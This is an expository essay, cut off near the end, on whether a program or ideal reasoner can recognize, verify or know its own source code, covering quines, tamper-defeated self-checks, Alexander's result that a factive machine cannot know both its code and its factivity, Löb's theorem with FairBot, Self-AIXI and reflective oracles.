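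A program can print its own source code without recognizing it. For example, a program that lists every possible text, shortest first, will eventually print its own source code, but it will treat that text like all the others. To recognize its own source code, a program must respond differently to it than to any other text.

Fenner's "That's me!" exercise asks for such a program. To get one from the recursion theorem, we let f(x, y) be "yes" if x and y are the same text and "no" otherwise. In Python, we only have to change the printing instruction of the 31-character quine, again in both halves:

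```
s='s=%r;print(input()==s%%s)';print(input()==s%s)
```

Here `input()` reads one line of text, and `==` tests whether two texts are equal. The program rebuilds its own 49 characters, compares them with the input line, and prints `True` if they match and `False` otherwise. It gives the right answer for every possible input line.

The commenter was therefore right that an agent can check a text from outside by simple comparison. If this program is given the file labelled "your source code", it will correctly accept or reject the label.

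According to slides for a 2013 computing course at UC Davis, a programmer may write "obtain your own description" as a line of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then use the description in any way. The shorthand is convenient, but "obtain" suggests that the program looks up its code somewhere. The 49-character program only rebuilds a text from 25 characters that a programmer put in it.

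### A program with a false self-description

In Python, the sign `#` tells the interpreter to ignore the rest of the line. Suppose someone adds this sign to the end of the program:

```
s='s=%r;print(input()==s%%s)';print(input()==s%s)#
```

This is a different program, with 50 characters instead of 49. It still rebuilds the 49-character text, so it prints `True` when it reads the original program's source code and `False` when it reads its own. Both answers are wrong. Yet for any input, it carries out the same instructions as the original, in the same order and with the same memory contents.

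We can do this to any program that identifies itself as a text s, however elaborate its reasoning is before or after the answer. Adding the sign to the end of s one or more times gives a different program that goes through exactly the same reasoning and also concludes "I am s". Only the original program is right, so a program can't use that conclusion to determine which of them it is.

One could object that a sign the interpreter ignores makes no practical difference. But the addition could also be an instruction that does something:

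```
s='s=%r;print(input()==s%%s)';print(input()==s%s);print(7)
```

This 58-character program runs just like the original until it has given its answer, and then it prints 7. The added instruction could instead delete a file, or do so only on one day of the year. A commenter in the thread gave a similar example of two agents with identical experiences and memories, one of which has a rootkit (concealed software that takes control of a machine) that makes it betray its partner. Neither agent could tell from its memories which one it was.

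More reasoning doesn't help either. The original program could contain a mathematical proof that the 49-character text, when run, answers `True` to itself and `False` to everything else. But the proof is about a text, so the 50-character program could contain the same proof and it would still be correct. To conclude "I recognize myself", a program also needs the premise that it is running this text, which the proof doesn't provide.

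Tychonievich (2012) describes quining as a way to get self-reference without needing a notion of "self" or "this". His example is a sentence based on the work of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, after whom quines are named:

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

Quine's sentence describes how to construct a sentence, and the result happens to be Quine's sentence itself. If we replace the second "falsehood" with "boredom", the new sentence no longer refers to itself. It means that Quine's original sentence is boring.

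The word "this" refers to whatever sentence it occurs in. "This sentence has five words" is true, and inserting "just" before "five" makes it false, but the sentence is still about itself. A quine has no such word. Its stored text describes one particular program, and still describes that program after someone changes the instructions around it. The constant that Jones describes, whose value is the text of the running program, does work like "this", but only because the interpreter supplies the text from outside.

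### Two stored copies

An engineer's natural response would be to store the self-description twice and compare the copies. Here is a program that does this:

```
a='a=%r;b=%r;print(a==b and a%%(a,b))';b='a=%r;b=%r;print(a==b and a%%(a,b))';print(a==b and a%(a,b))
```

The names `a` and `b` each hold the same 34 characters. The last instruction compares them and prints `False` if they differ. If they match, it inserts both copies at the places marked `%r` and prints the result, which is the program's own 101-character source code.

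This table shows what happens when someone changes the program:

| Change | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program's own text | Correct |
| `print` becomes `Print` in the first copy | `False` | The program detects the change |
| `print` becomes `Print` in both copies | A text whose last instruction begins with `Print` | One character is wrong, and the program doesn't detect it |
| `a%(a,b)` becomes `b%(a,b)` in the last instruction | The original program's text | One character is wrong, and the program doesn't detect it |

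The program passes the forum's test if S is one of the copies and the other copy belongs to the "rest of the agent", but changing both copies in the same way defeats it. The last row of the table shows a more serious failure, in which changing a single character outside both copies is enough. The copies still match each other but no longer match the instruction that is running. The program can't compare them with that instruction because it has access only to the texts stored under `a` and `b`.

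With a third copy, the program could repair one damaged copy by using the version that the other two share. But someone who can make the same change to two copies can make it to any number of them.

Extra copies still help against accidents. Suppose a fault replaces one random character in each of the two copies with another of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. The program misses this only if the fault hits the same position in both copies (a 1 in 34 chance) and puts the same wrong character there (a 1 in 94 chance), so the overall chance of a miss is about 1 in 3,200. Someone who edits the program on purpose can make the two changes match every time, so the check gives no protection against them.

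Programmers have also built quines that survive some damage to their instructions. If we delete any single character from a "rad-hard" quine, it still prints its original source code, including the missing character. These quines are the programming counterpart of radiation-hardened chips, which engineers build to keep working when particles from cosmic rays hit them. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, explains on its blog that these particles can make a chip malfunction, a serious problem in satellites.

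This construction doesn't give the damaged program a correct description of itself, because the text the program prints is one character longer than the program itself. That suits satellite engineers, who need the program restored to what it should be. But the agent in the forum's question wanted to know what its program actually is, which for a damaged program differs from what it should be.

### Which changes a check can detect

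Whether a check is reliable therefore depends on which programs might be running. Here, a check is reliable for a set of programs if every program in the set gives the right answer about itself. The two-copy check is reliable for a set that contains the original program and every working version of it with one wrong character in one copy, but not if the set also includes a version with the same wrong character in both copies.

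The forum's verdict is correct only if it means that no internal check is reliable against arbitrary changes to the program that runs it. For any such check, some possible program has an extra instruction that the check overlooks, and another has an unconditional "yes" in place of the check.

A check can still be reliable if a trustworthy builder has limited the possibilities. If the builder wrote the 49-character program correctly and nobody has changed it since, its answers are right for every input. This is what the reply in the thread meant by having to assume something about the agent, and the assumption is reasonable for much of the software people use. The builder can confirm it by reading the program, or by running it once and comparing texts, but the program can't confirm it from inside, because the 50-character version could also contain a statement that its builder was careful.

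No automatic inspector can take the builder's place by reading programs and determining, for every one, whether it recognizes itself. The argument is much like the one for Rice's theorem. A program could run any other program first and only then compare its input with its own text, so the inspector would have to solve the halting problem. Still, anyone who knows a little Python can see that the 49-character program works.

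The correctly built program might still know its source code even though it can't verify it. Some philosophers hold that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. By that standard, the original program could know that it is the 49-character text, while the 50-character program would believe the same thing and be wrong. That seems a fair use of the word "know", but this standard doesn't help an agent find out which of the two programs it is, because the agent would have to know whether its builder was reliable before it could tell whether it had knowledge.

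A commenter in the thread suggested that the agent consider only the line of reasoning that leads to its choice, and ask whether someone else would be likely to arrive at the same reasoning and find it convincing. Another commenter replied that this treats the line of reasoning as an agent and again assumes that it knows itself perfectly. The larger agent may have supplied that knowledge, but the smaller one takes it "on faith". The objection seems right, because a part of a program that contains a description of itself is in the same position as a whole program that does.

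### Whether this is only ordinary scepticism

A reader might object that none of this is specific to self-knowledge, since a corrupted reasoner can get anything wrong. If someone rewires a calculator so that 2 + 2 gives 5, adding 2 and 2 again won't reveal the error, and a second circuit for checking sums could be rewired too. We don't normally conclude from this that sums can't be verified. On this view, an agent has no more reason to worry about its source code than about its arithmetic.

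The objection is right about changes that break the program's reasoning. If someone replaces the comparison in the 49-character program with an unconditional `True`, the program's answers are worthless, like those of the rewired calculator. To verify anything, including facts about ourselves, we have to assume that some of our reasoning works.

The 50-character program is wrong about its source code only because of a character that the interpreter ignores. It compares texts correctly, its memory works, and the interpreter carries out its instructions as intended. If we add the same character to a program that computes 2 + 2, the program still gives 4, and 4 is still the right answer. A change to a program affects its arithmetic only if it interferes with the instructions that do the arithmetic, but any change to its text makes a previously correct description of that text false. An agent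 can therefore reason without error and still be wrong about its own code, which can't happen with 2 + 2.

Without evidence, an agent cannot work out a fact about the outside world, such as the temperature of a room, however carefully it reasons. But a thermometer's reading changes when the room gets warmer, so an agent that can read it has evidence about the temperature. The thermometer may be faulty, which is a reason for ordinary scepticism, but the agent's belief is at least connected to the temperature.

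A quine has no such connection to its own code, because its self-description was fixed before the run began. The agent's problem is therefore more specific than a general doubt about whether its reasoning works, and a remedy could be to give it an instrument that responds to the code actually running. The reader oracle in the forum thread was meant to be such an instrument, though an agent that consults one has to trust its reading.

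## The case from the logic of knowledge: own code or own truthfulness, not both

An agent with a correct description of its own program may count as knowing its code even though it can't check the description from inside. But logicians have found a further limit that applies even then. If an ideal reasoner is *factive*, meaning that everything it knows is true, it can know its own code or know that it is factive, but not both.

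### The knowing machine

Samuel Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines a machine that lists sentences one after another and knows exactly those it eventually lists. Some are about numbers, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and others are about the machine's own knowledge. K(φ) means "I know φ", where φ can be any sentence, so the list may contain K(1 + 1 = 2) and K(K(1 + 1 = 2)). Alexander leaves aside whether the machine is conscious or intelligent.

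He makes five assumptions about the machine. Here φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ", and φ ↔ ψ means "φ if and only if ψ".

- It knows every sentence that is true by logic alone.
- It knows the standard axioms of arithmetic.
- If it knows φ → ψ and also knows φ, then it knows ψ.
- It knows that it meets the three conditions above.
- It is factive: K(φ) → φ.

A machine that lists every sentence isn't factive, because its list includes 0 ≠ 0. A machine that lists only the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic is factive, but it doesn't know that it is, because those axioms don't contain K.

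We can number all programs in such a way that a program's text and its number determine each other. Let W_e be the set of sentences that program number e lists. To know its own code, the machine must know, for one particular e,

K(φ) ↔ φ ∈ W_e for every sentence φ,

where ∈ means "is in". To know its own factivity, it must know K(φ) → φ for every φ.

Knowing one's code in this sense requires less than having the exact text, because the condition holds for the number of every program that lists the same sentences. By this standard, the 50-character program that incorrectly identified itself as the 49-character one would have been right, because the two behave alike.

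### The proof

Arithmetic can describe what programs do, because we can encode both texts and program runs as numbers. For any e, there is a sentence G such that the axioms of arithmetic prove

G ↔ G ∉ W_e.

G amounts to "program e never lists this sentence". Gödel showed how to build such sentences, using much the same method as Quine's sentence about its own quotation.

Now suppose that a machine meets the five assumptions, and that it knows both its code e and its own factivity. It then knows three sentences about G:

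| Name | Sentence | Why the machine knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | G ↔ G ∉ W_e | It knows arithmetic and logic |
| Code | K(G) ↔ G ∈ W_e | It knows its own code |
| Factivity | K(G) → G | It knows its own factivity |

All three are true, because the machine is factive. They lead to a contradiction:

1. Suppose G is false. By Arithmetic, G is in W_e.
2. By Code, the machine knows G.
3. By Factivity, G is true. This contradicts the supposition, so G is true after all.
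4. The machine knows the three sentences and can reason as we just did, so it knows G.
5. By Code, G is in W_e.
6. By Arithmetic, G is false, which contradicts step 3.

So no such machine exists. The proof uses Code in steps 2 and 5, and Factivity in step 3. Step 4 requires that the machine *know* these sentences, because it has to carry out steps 2 and 3 itself.

A factive machine that knows its code but not its factivity gets stuck after step 2. It can work out that it knows G if and only if G is false, but it can't conclude that G is true. We can, because we know the machine is factive. A machine that knows its factivity but not its code gets stuck one step earlier, because nothing it knows connects W_e with its own knowledge.

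### Whether the code is to blame

The code may contribute less to the contradiction than it seems to, because the Knower Paradox produces a contradiction without involving any program. Suppose the language allowed a sentence H equivalent to "I don't know H". If H were false, the machine would know H, and H would be true, since whatever the machine knows is true. So H is true, and a machine that knows its own factivity can work this out. But then it knows H, so H is false.

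Logicians avoid this inconsistency by treating K as an operator, which goes in front of a sentence much like "not". The sentence H can be written only if K is a predicate, which applies to the numbers that encode sentences. Cheng (2019) writes in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that theories that treat this kind of knowledge as a predicate risk inconsistency. Knowing one's code brings back that risk, because "is in W_e" is a predicate of numbers, and the machine knows that this predicate coincides with K.

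The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz mentions the Knower Paradox in an objection to arguments that use Gödel's theorem to conclude that minds aren't machines. These arguments assume that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes, and he thinks there are strong reasons to doubt that we can.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) gives some support for blaming known factivity rather than known code. It shows that K can be a predicate without contradicting arithmetic, as long as factivity is true of the agent but the agent isn't required to know it. Giving up known factivity therefore removes both contradictions, whereas giving up known code removes only the one about W_e.

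### Benacerraf and Reinhardt

The result grew out of a dispute about whether people are machines. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that they aren't, because any consistent machine that can do arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved, and a person can see that the sentence is true. Paul Benacerraf answered him in 1967. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a reprint of that answer, reconstructs the argument from three assumptions about a program and the set W of sentences it can prove:

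- I can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything in W follows from what I can prove.
- W contains everything that follows from what I can prove.

Benacerraf reasons that he can't prove anything false, so whatever follows from his proofs is consistent. He has just proved this, so he can also prove that W is consistent. Since he has the program for W, he can express its consistency as a sentence of arithmetic. By the last assumption W contains this sentence, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

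Lucas would give up the last assumption and conclude that he can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf replies that the contradiction only shows that the three assumptions can't all be true. He may well be a Turing machine, but then perhaps he "cannot ascertain which one". In that case, he writes, his nature prevents him from obeying the injunction "know thyself". The argument also applies to a copy of himself whose program he can read, because he couldn't prove both things about the copy that the first two assumptions require. One person he explained this to concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, but Benacerraf took no side.

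Benacerraf suggests that his program might be too complex for him to identify, but complexity doesn't cause the contradiction. An ideal reasoner's program can be short, since it needs only a few kinds of axioms and a procedure for drawing consequences from them. The contradiction depends more on known factivity, an easily missed assumption that he uses when he counts "I can't prove anything false" among the things he can prove.

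Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he had offered a way to refute any particular machine an opponent puts forward, not a direct proof that minds aren't machines. But an opponent who claims only that Lucas is *some* machine gives him no program to refute. Even if the opponent names one, Lucas must first establish that it is consistent.

In the mid-1980s, the logician William Reinhardt formalized the argument in epistemic arithmetic, which adds a knowledge operator, K, to ordinary arithmetic. He proved that "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one" contradicts the system, but conjectured that "I know I am a Turing machine" does not. The second claim doesn't require the agent to know which machine it is.

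Alexander points out that Reinhardt's proof assumes known factivity without stating it as a separate condition. In Alexander's list of five assumptions, the machine knows that it meets the first three. Reinhardt in effect includes factivity among those, so his machine automatically knows that it is factive.

### A machine that knows it has some code

Reinhardt's conjecture was right. Carlson (2000), in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, proved that a factive machine can know that it is factive and also know that it has some code. Together with Reinhardt's own results, this settles three claims about a reasoner that knows its own factivity:

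| Claim | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|
| Some program lists exactly what I know | Yes |
| I know that some program lists exactly what I know | Yes |
| There is a particular program of which I know that it lists exactly what I know | No |

Cheng argues that a machine can't find its own code by searching, even if it knows it has one, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can sort all programs into those that list exactly what the machine knows and those that don't. This argument doesn't rule out someone telling the machine the right code. Reinhardt's result is stronger here, because it implies that the machine couldn't come to know that the code was right, whoever supplied it.

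Carlson's proof is hard because the machine's knowledge includes the claim that all its knowledge is true. Proving that the machine is factive requires proving this claim, which is circular. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) explains how *stratification* avoids the circularity by replacing the single K with many, each labelled with a stage. A K with a given label covers only what follows from axioms with lower labels. The axioms at each stage can therefore state that what is known at earlier stages is true, and we can prove the axioms true one stage at a time.

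The labels are ordinals, numbers that continue beyond all the whole numbers. We have to erase them at the end to recover the original machine. This is safe because every proof uses only finitely many labels, and we can replace the high ones with lower ones arranged in the same pattern. Carlson needed deep results about ordinals for this step. Alexander's *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a weaker version of the conjecture by more elementary methods.

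### A machine that knows exactly which code it has

Alexander (2014), in *A machine that knows its own code*, gives up known factivity instead. His construction uses the recursion theorem. Apart from some details about sentences with variables, it has five steps.

1. For each program number n, write down a set of axioms Σ(n). It contains the axioms of arithmetic, some rules for K (for instance, that the machine knows whatever follows from what it knows) and every sentence of the form K(φ) ↔ φ ∈ W_n. For each axiom, it also contains the statement that the machine knows that axiom. It doesn't contain factivity.
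2. Write a program that takes any n and lists everything that follows from Σ(n). It can do this by going through all possible proofs and listing their conclusions.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that performs this task on its own number. So W_e contains exactly the consequences of Σ(e), and the axioms in Σ(e) are about e itself.
4. Let K(φ) mean that φ follows from Σ(e). Then K(φ) is true exactly when φ is in W_e, so the sentences K(φ) ↔ φ ∈ W_e are true. They are also among the axioms, so the machine knows them. It therefore knows its own code.
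5. Check that the other axioms are true as well. Since logic never leads from truths to a falsehood, everything that follows from Σ(e) is true, and the machine is factive.

For most choices of n, the axioms in Σ(n) are not all true. If program n lists nothing, for example, Σ(n) implies both that the machine knows no sentence and that it knows the axioms of arithmetic. The recursion theorem supplies an n for which every axiom in Σ(n) is true.

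Step 5 also shows why Alexander leaves out factivity. If K(φ) → φ were an axiom, we would have to check that it was true before we could conclude that the machine lists only truths. But factivity is true only if the machine lists only truths, so the proof would be circular. No other proof could avoid this, because by the impossibility result, adding factivity to these axioms makes them false for every e.

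The machine's ignorance about its own truthfulness extends beyond G and other exotic sentences. It never lists "I don't know that 0 = 1", although this is true, because listing it would amount to proving its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, implies that the machine also can't list K(φ) → φ for any φ that it doesn't already know.

The machine knows its code because Alexander chose e so that the listed sentences about e would be true, not because the machine checked anything. The construction therefore shows that correct knowledge of one's own code is possible, but it does not solve the problem of verifying a self-description.

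### Why quines are compatible with the result

The impossibility result is compatible with the recursion theorem, which lets any program obtain its own text, because a program can have that text without knowing that it lists exactly what the program knows. For example, we could make Carlson's machine print its own source code before it begins its list. The printed text would be correct, but the machine would still not know, in Alexander's sense, that the text was its own.

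Such a machine can know a great deal about the program it prints. If program e lists 1 + 1 = 2, it does so after a finite number of steps, and arithmetic can prove the outcome of any finite run. Carlson's machine also knows what it knows, so for every sentence φ on its list, it knows both K(φ) and φ ∈ W_e. But it can't know that K(φ) and φ ∈ W_e also match for all the sentences that are not on the list, including G.

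The proof also involves no simulation. Its six steps mention W_e, but none of them requires running program e, and the argument would be the same if e took a billion years to list its first sentence. Alexander's machine doesn't run itself either, so the unending nesting in the regress argument doesn't occur. The machine rebuilds its own number, writes down axioms about that number and searches for proofs. It never finishes, but only because there are infinitely many sentences to list, and each sentence it knows appears after a finite time.

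The conflict depends on the machine reasoning about itself. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander constructs infinite families of factive machines, in which every machine knows the exact code of every machine in the family, including itself. Each also knows that the machines ranked below it are factive. In a family of two, the upper machine knows the lower one's code and knows that it is factive, so it can prove the lower machine's sentence G by steps 1 to 3. No contradiction follows, because G is about the lower machine's list, and the upper machine can put G on its own list without making G false.

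### How far the result applies to real agents

No real agent draws every consequence of what it knows. Benacerraf acknowledged that a deduction might be too long or complicated for him to follow. An agent with limited powers of deduction can consistently know its own code, that whatever it knows is true, and the theorem about G, as long as it never combines them in a deduction. G is then true because the agent never asserts it.

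In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander describes something similar in his own case. He would like to assert that the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) is true and that he doesn't know it, meaning he is confident he will never discover a proof. This position is inconsistent for an ideal mathematician, who could find the proof, but Alexander expects he could work with it all his life without ever stating a contradiction.

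But the argument about G is much easier to find than a proof of the four-colour theorem. It takes six short steps, and the only long part is writing out G, which must include the text of program e. An agent that can build a quine and follow a logic textbook could do this. Assuming unlimited deduction simplifies the theorem, but the same problem arises for an agent capable of only a little deduction.

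The assumption of perfect truth is less realistic, but the proof also shows that an agent that makes mistakes would contradict itself if it had a correct description of its code and believed that all its beliefs were true. Let K(φ) now mean "I believe φ". By steps 1 to 4, such an agent comes to believe G. So G is in W_e, and G is false. The agent can confirm that G is in W_e, because a finite run of the program lists it, and so it also comes to believe that G is false.

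Few people believe that everything they believe is true, and a real agent has good reason not to. It could instead believe that 99 percent of its conclusions are true, which the proof doesn't refute, because step 3 requires the guarantee to hold for G in particular. Real agents also receive new information, whereas W_e is a fixed list that the program produces without any input. To know its code in Alexander's sense, such an agent would need to know what it would believe for every possible input.

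Doing without the guarantee can still be inconvenient. Suppose an agent finds a note in its memory saying that it proved φ last week, but it has since deleted the proof. To use φ now, it has to infer φ from "I proved φ", which known factivity would allow. An agent that knows its code and reasons like Alexander's machine can't make that inference in general, so it has to prove φ again or accept it as only very likely.

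## Does predicting oneself require simulating oneself?

Suppose we insert the line `p = 2 * n + 6` after the second line of the five-line program. The program now has its output in memory three steps before printing it, without simulating anything. A person, not the program, did the algebra, but the example still shows that self-prediction doesn't always need the finished self-simulation that the regress argument assumes.

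*Diagonalization*, a post about acting unpredictably against an adversary, made a similar claim about two agents. It argued that if one can predict the other, the second can't also predict the first, because this would trigger an infinite regress. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that the argument works only if one agent does the opposite of what the other predicts, and that otherwise there is no regress. His example was a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program. The post's description of the proof was then revised.

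The bound on self-simulation does extend to pairs. Let agents A and B take T_A and T_B steps, and let each simulate the other to the end, with at least k steps for starting up and c steps for every simulated step. Then

T_A ≥ k + cT_B and T_B ≥ k + cT_A.

Together these give T_A ≥ k + ck + c²T_A, which is impossible when k and c are at least 1. So at most one of the two can finish simulating the other.

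This doesn't refute Nesov, who was writing about prediction in general. But his example doesn't establish much, because printing another program's text doesn't involve working out what that program will do. A better reply to the regress argument would be a way for a program to predict itself without having to finish simulating itself. There are at least four such methods, and all have drawbacks.

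### A chance of stopping at every level

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) keeps the simulation but lets it stop at random. Two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Before they choose, a device simulates their whole situation, including the device itself, and shows them the result. The simulated players therefore see a simulation too, and the recursion could go on forever. To prevent this, each simulation has a small probability, such as 1 percent, of not starting. The players at the level where this happens choose without seeing a result. The players one level up see those choices and make their own, and this continues up to the real players.

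If the refusal probability is 5 percent at each level, the probability of more than n levels, counting the real one, is 0.95^n. The average is 1/0.05 = 20 levels, and about 0.6 percent of runs have more than 100. Every run ends with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on the number of levels a run can have.

This depends on there being only one simulation per level. Suppose each run attempts two independent simulations, each of which goes ahead with probability 0.95, and let q be the probability that the whole thing ends. For that to happen, each attempt must either be refused or start a run that itself ends, so

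q = (0.05 + 0.95q)².

The solutions are q = 1 and q ≈ 0.0028. The smaller one is correct because the probability that the recursion ends within a given depth never rises above 0.0028. That probability is 0.0025 with no nested simulations, 0.00274 with at most one nested level and 0.00277 with at most two. The recursion therefore has about a 99.7 percent chance of never ending.

| Chance of refusal | Average levels, one simulation each | More than 100 levels | Chance of ending, two simulations each |
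|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.6% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2 | practically never | 100% |

With two attempts per level, the device has to block at least half of them to guarantee that the runs end, because otherwise each run starts more than one new run on average. This case would arise if three agents each simulated the other two separately. Kovarik and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all the players into one joint simulation.

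The running time also depends on how the levels are run. If every simulated agent ran an interpreter inside the interpreter above it, and each interpreter slowed execution tenfold, one step at the twentieth nested level would take 10^20 real steps. Every run would still end, but the average running time would be infinite, because each further level is only slightly less likely than the last and takes ten times as long. In the design by Kovarik and colleagues, a single procedure calls itself and runs the players directly at each level, so 20 levels take about 20 times the work of one.

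All of this stays within the time bound because the agent never simulates its own run. The run it simulates has separate random draws and is always at least one level shorter. So an agent that has watched 12 levels has seen what agents with its source code did after watching 0 to 11 levels, but not what one does after watching 12, which is the choice it now has to make. If its rule is to cooperate unless it has seen a defection, the earlier levels are a good guide. But the rule could also depend on the number of levels, in which case the agent has to extrapolate.

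The agent also can't tell whether it is real. With a 5 percent refusal rate, it should assign a 95 percent probability to being simulated, however many levels it has watched. This uncertainty makes cooperation possible, because an agent gains from defecting only if it is real, and the players watching a simulated defection might punish it. A fixed limit, such as 100 simulations, would also end the recursion, but an agent that had watched 100 would know it was real and defect. An agent that had watched 99 would then know that any players above it were going to defect, so it would defect too, and the same reasoning would apply to agents that had watched fewer.

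For this to work, a simulation has to look exactly like reality to the agent inside it. Kovarik and colleagues think this is possible in simple cases. In their example, Alice and Bob each give a third party a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount to donate to a charity. If the programs had to log in to online bank accounts instead, the third party would need to build a convincing replica of the bank.

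### Proving one's own output

A program can also look for a proof about itself. Fix a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves only truths, and consider this program, which gets its own text from the recursion theorem:

```
L:  go through all texts, shortest first
    if one is a proof that L prints 1, print 1 and stop
```

If L prints 1, there is a proof that it does, since arithmetic can prove the outcome of any finite run. If there is no such proof, L searches forever. *Löb's theorem* rules out the second possibility, although both look consistent. The theorem states that if the system proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "the system has a proof of φ", then it proves φ.

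Let φ be "L prints 1". If the system has a proof of φ, then L will eventually reach it and print 1. The system can prove this from the text of L, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so L finds a proof and prints 1.

The theorem may look like a trick, but its proof is short:

1. Gödel's method provides a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence has a proof, then φ".
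2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the system proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ. So it proves φ.
3. We assumed □φ → φ, so φ is true. This shows that if ψ has a proof, then φ.
4. But that is what ψ states. We have therefore proved ψ, so ψ has a proof.
5. By steps 3 and 4, φ.

The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves φ.

The proof establishes how L's search ends from the way L is built, without running L. It is also far shorter than the run it describes. If texts use 50 symbols and the proof is n symbols long, L has to check something like 50^n texts before it reaches the proof, and no text of n symbols could list all those steps. A proof can avoid the time bound because it doesn't have to list them.

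It also doesn't need the assumption that everything the system proves is true, which caused the trouble for machines that know their own code. The system only has to prove □φ → φ for one sentence φ, and it can because L makes φ true whenever L finds a proof of φ.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, apply Löb's theorem to programs that can read each other's source code before playing. They note that simulating the opponent is a natural strategy but leads to an infinite regress when two programs simulate each other. Their program FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

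Two FairBots playing each other both cooperate, though mutual defection may also seem possible. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". By design, □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, the system then proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can have different source code and even be written in different languages. A pair of FairBots is a much better example for Nesov's purposes than a pair of programs that print each other. Each FairBot correctly predicts the other, which is predicting it in turn, without a regress.

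Searching for a proof can take an impractical amount of computation. There are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols, and a formal proof about a program could easily be longer than 100 symbols. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that gives up after checking all proofs up to a certain length, and it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. They acknowledge that even this version might need intractably long computations. A real agent would have to search more cleverly, as mathematicians do.

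Proof search also fails for some programs. If we change L so that it prints 0 when it finds a proof that it prints 1, it searches forever, as Fenner's program R does, and never determines that it will search forever. Even a successful proof predicts an agent's output only if the text it is about is the agent's source code.

### Learning from past actions

People usually predict their own actions from their past behavior rather than by proof. Someone who has skipped breakfast every day for a year can be fairly sure they will skip it tomorrow without knowing anything about their brain. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own actions in much the same way.

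Self-AIXI is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. AIXI uses a mixture of all the environments in a very large class, weighting each by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits the observations so far. It then searches through all possible future courses of action for the best one. Self-AIXI has the same kind of mixture over environments but doesn't do the search. It predicts its own actions using a second mixture, over *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations.

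For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two policies, one that goes left 90 percent of the time and one that goes left 50 percent of the time. The mixture predicts "left" with probability 0.7. If the agent does go left, it treats that action as data and uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the first policy to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 0.64. The next prediction of "left" then rises to about 0.76.

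To choose an action, Self-AIXI estimates the future reward from each option, assuming it will behave afterwards as the mixture predicts. It then takes the option with the highest estimate, which is usually a small improvement on what the mixture would have done. Self-AIXI records this choice and the mixture learns from it, so the next estimates are based on slightly better predicted behaviour.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and an optimal agent with the same beliefs about its environment goes to zero over time. They assume that the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy, and that a technical condition they call "sensible off-policy" holds. This condition limits how much the agent could lose by departing from its usual behaviour, and they conjecture that it holds except for some exotic classes of environments. They also tested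 a practical approximation of Self-AIXI, which did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

The assumption about the policy class is hard to meet. Self-AIXI combines the predictions of every policy in the class, so it has Kosoy's problem of an agent that is too big for its own hypothesis space. Catt and colleagues leave finding an interesting class that meets the assumption to future work.

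*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the original assumptions unjustified and proposes a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action a small fraction of the time. The paper claims to prove that this version behaves nearly optimally in the long run without such ad hoc assumptions, though the agent never entirely stops acting at random.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems are about the long run and expected reward, so they don't guarantee a correct prediction of any particular action. If a program contains an instruction that deletes a file on one day of the year, its record for the other 364 days may not reveal the instruction, but anyone who could read the source code would see it.

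### An oracle that may answer at random

The policy-class problem would disappear if a program could query the behaviour of any program, including itself, and always get a usable answer. An ordinary predictor can't provide this, because a program could query the predictor about itself and then do the opposite of the prediction. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

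Programs that use the oracle can also toss coins, so each possible output has a probability. A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a number p, and the question is whether the program gives a certain output on that input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability.

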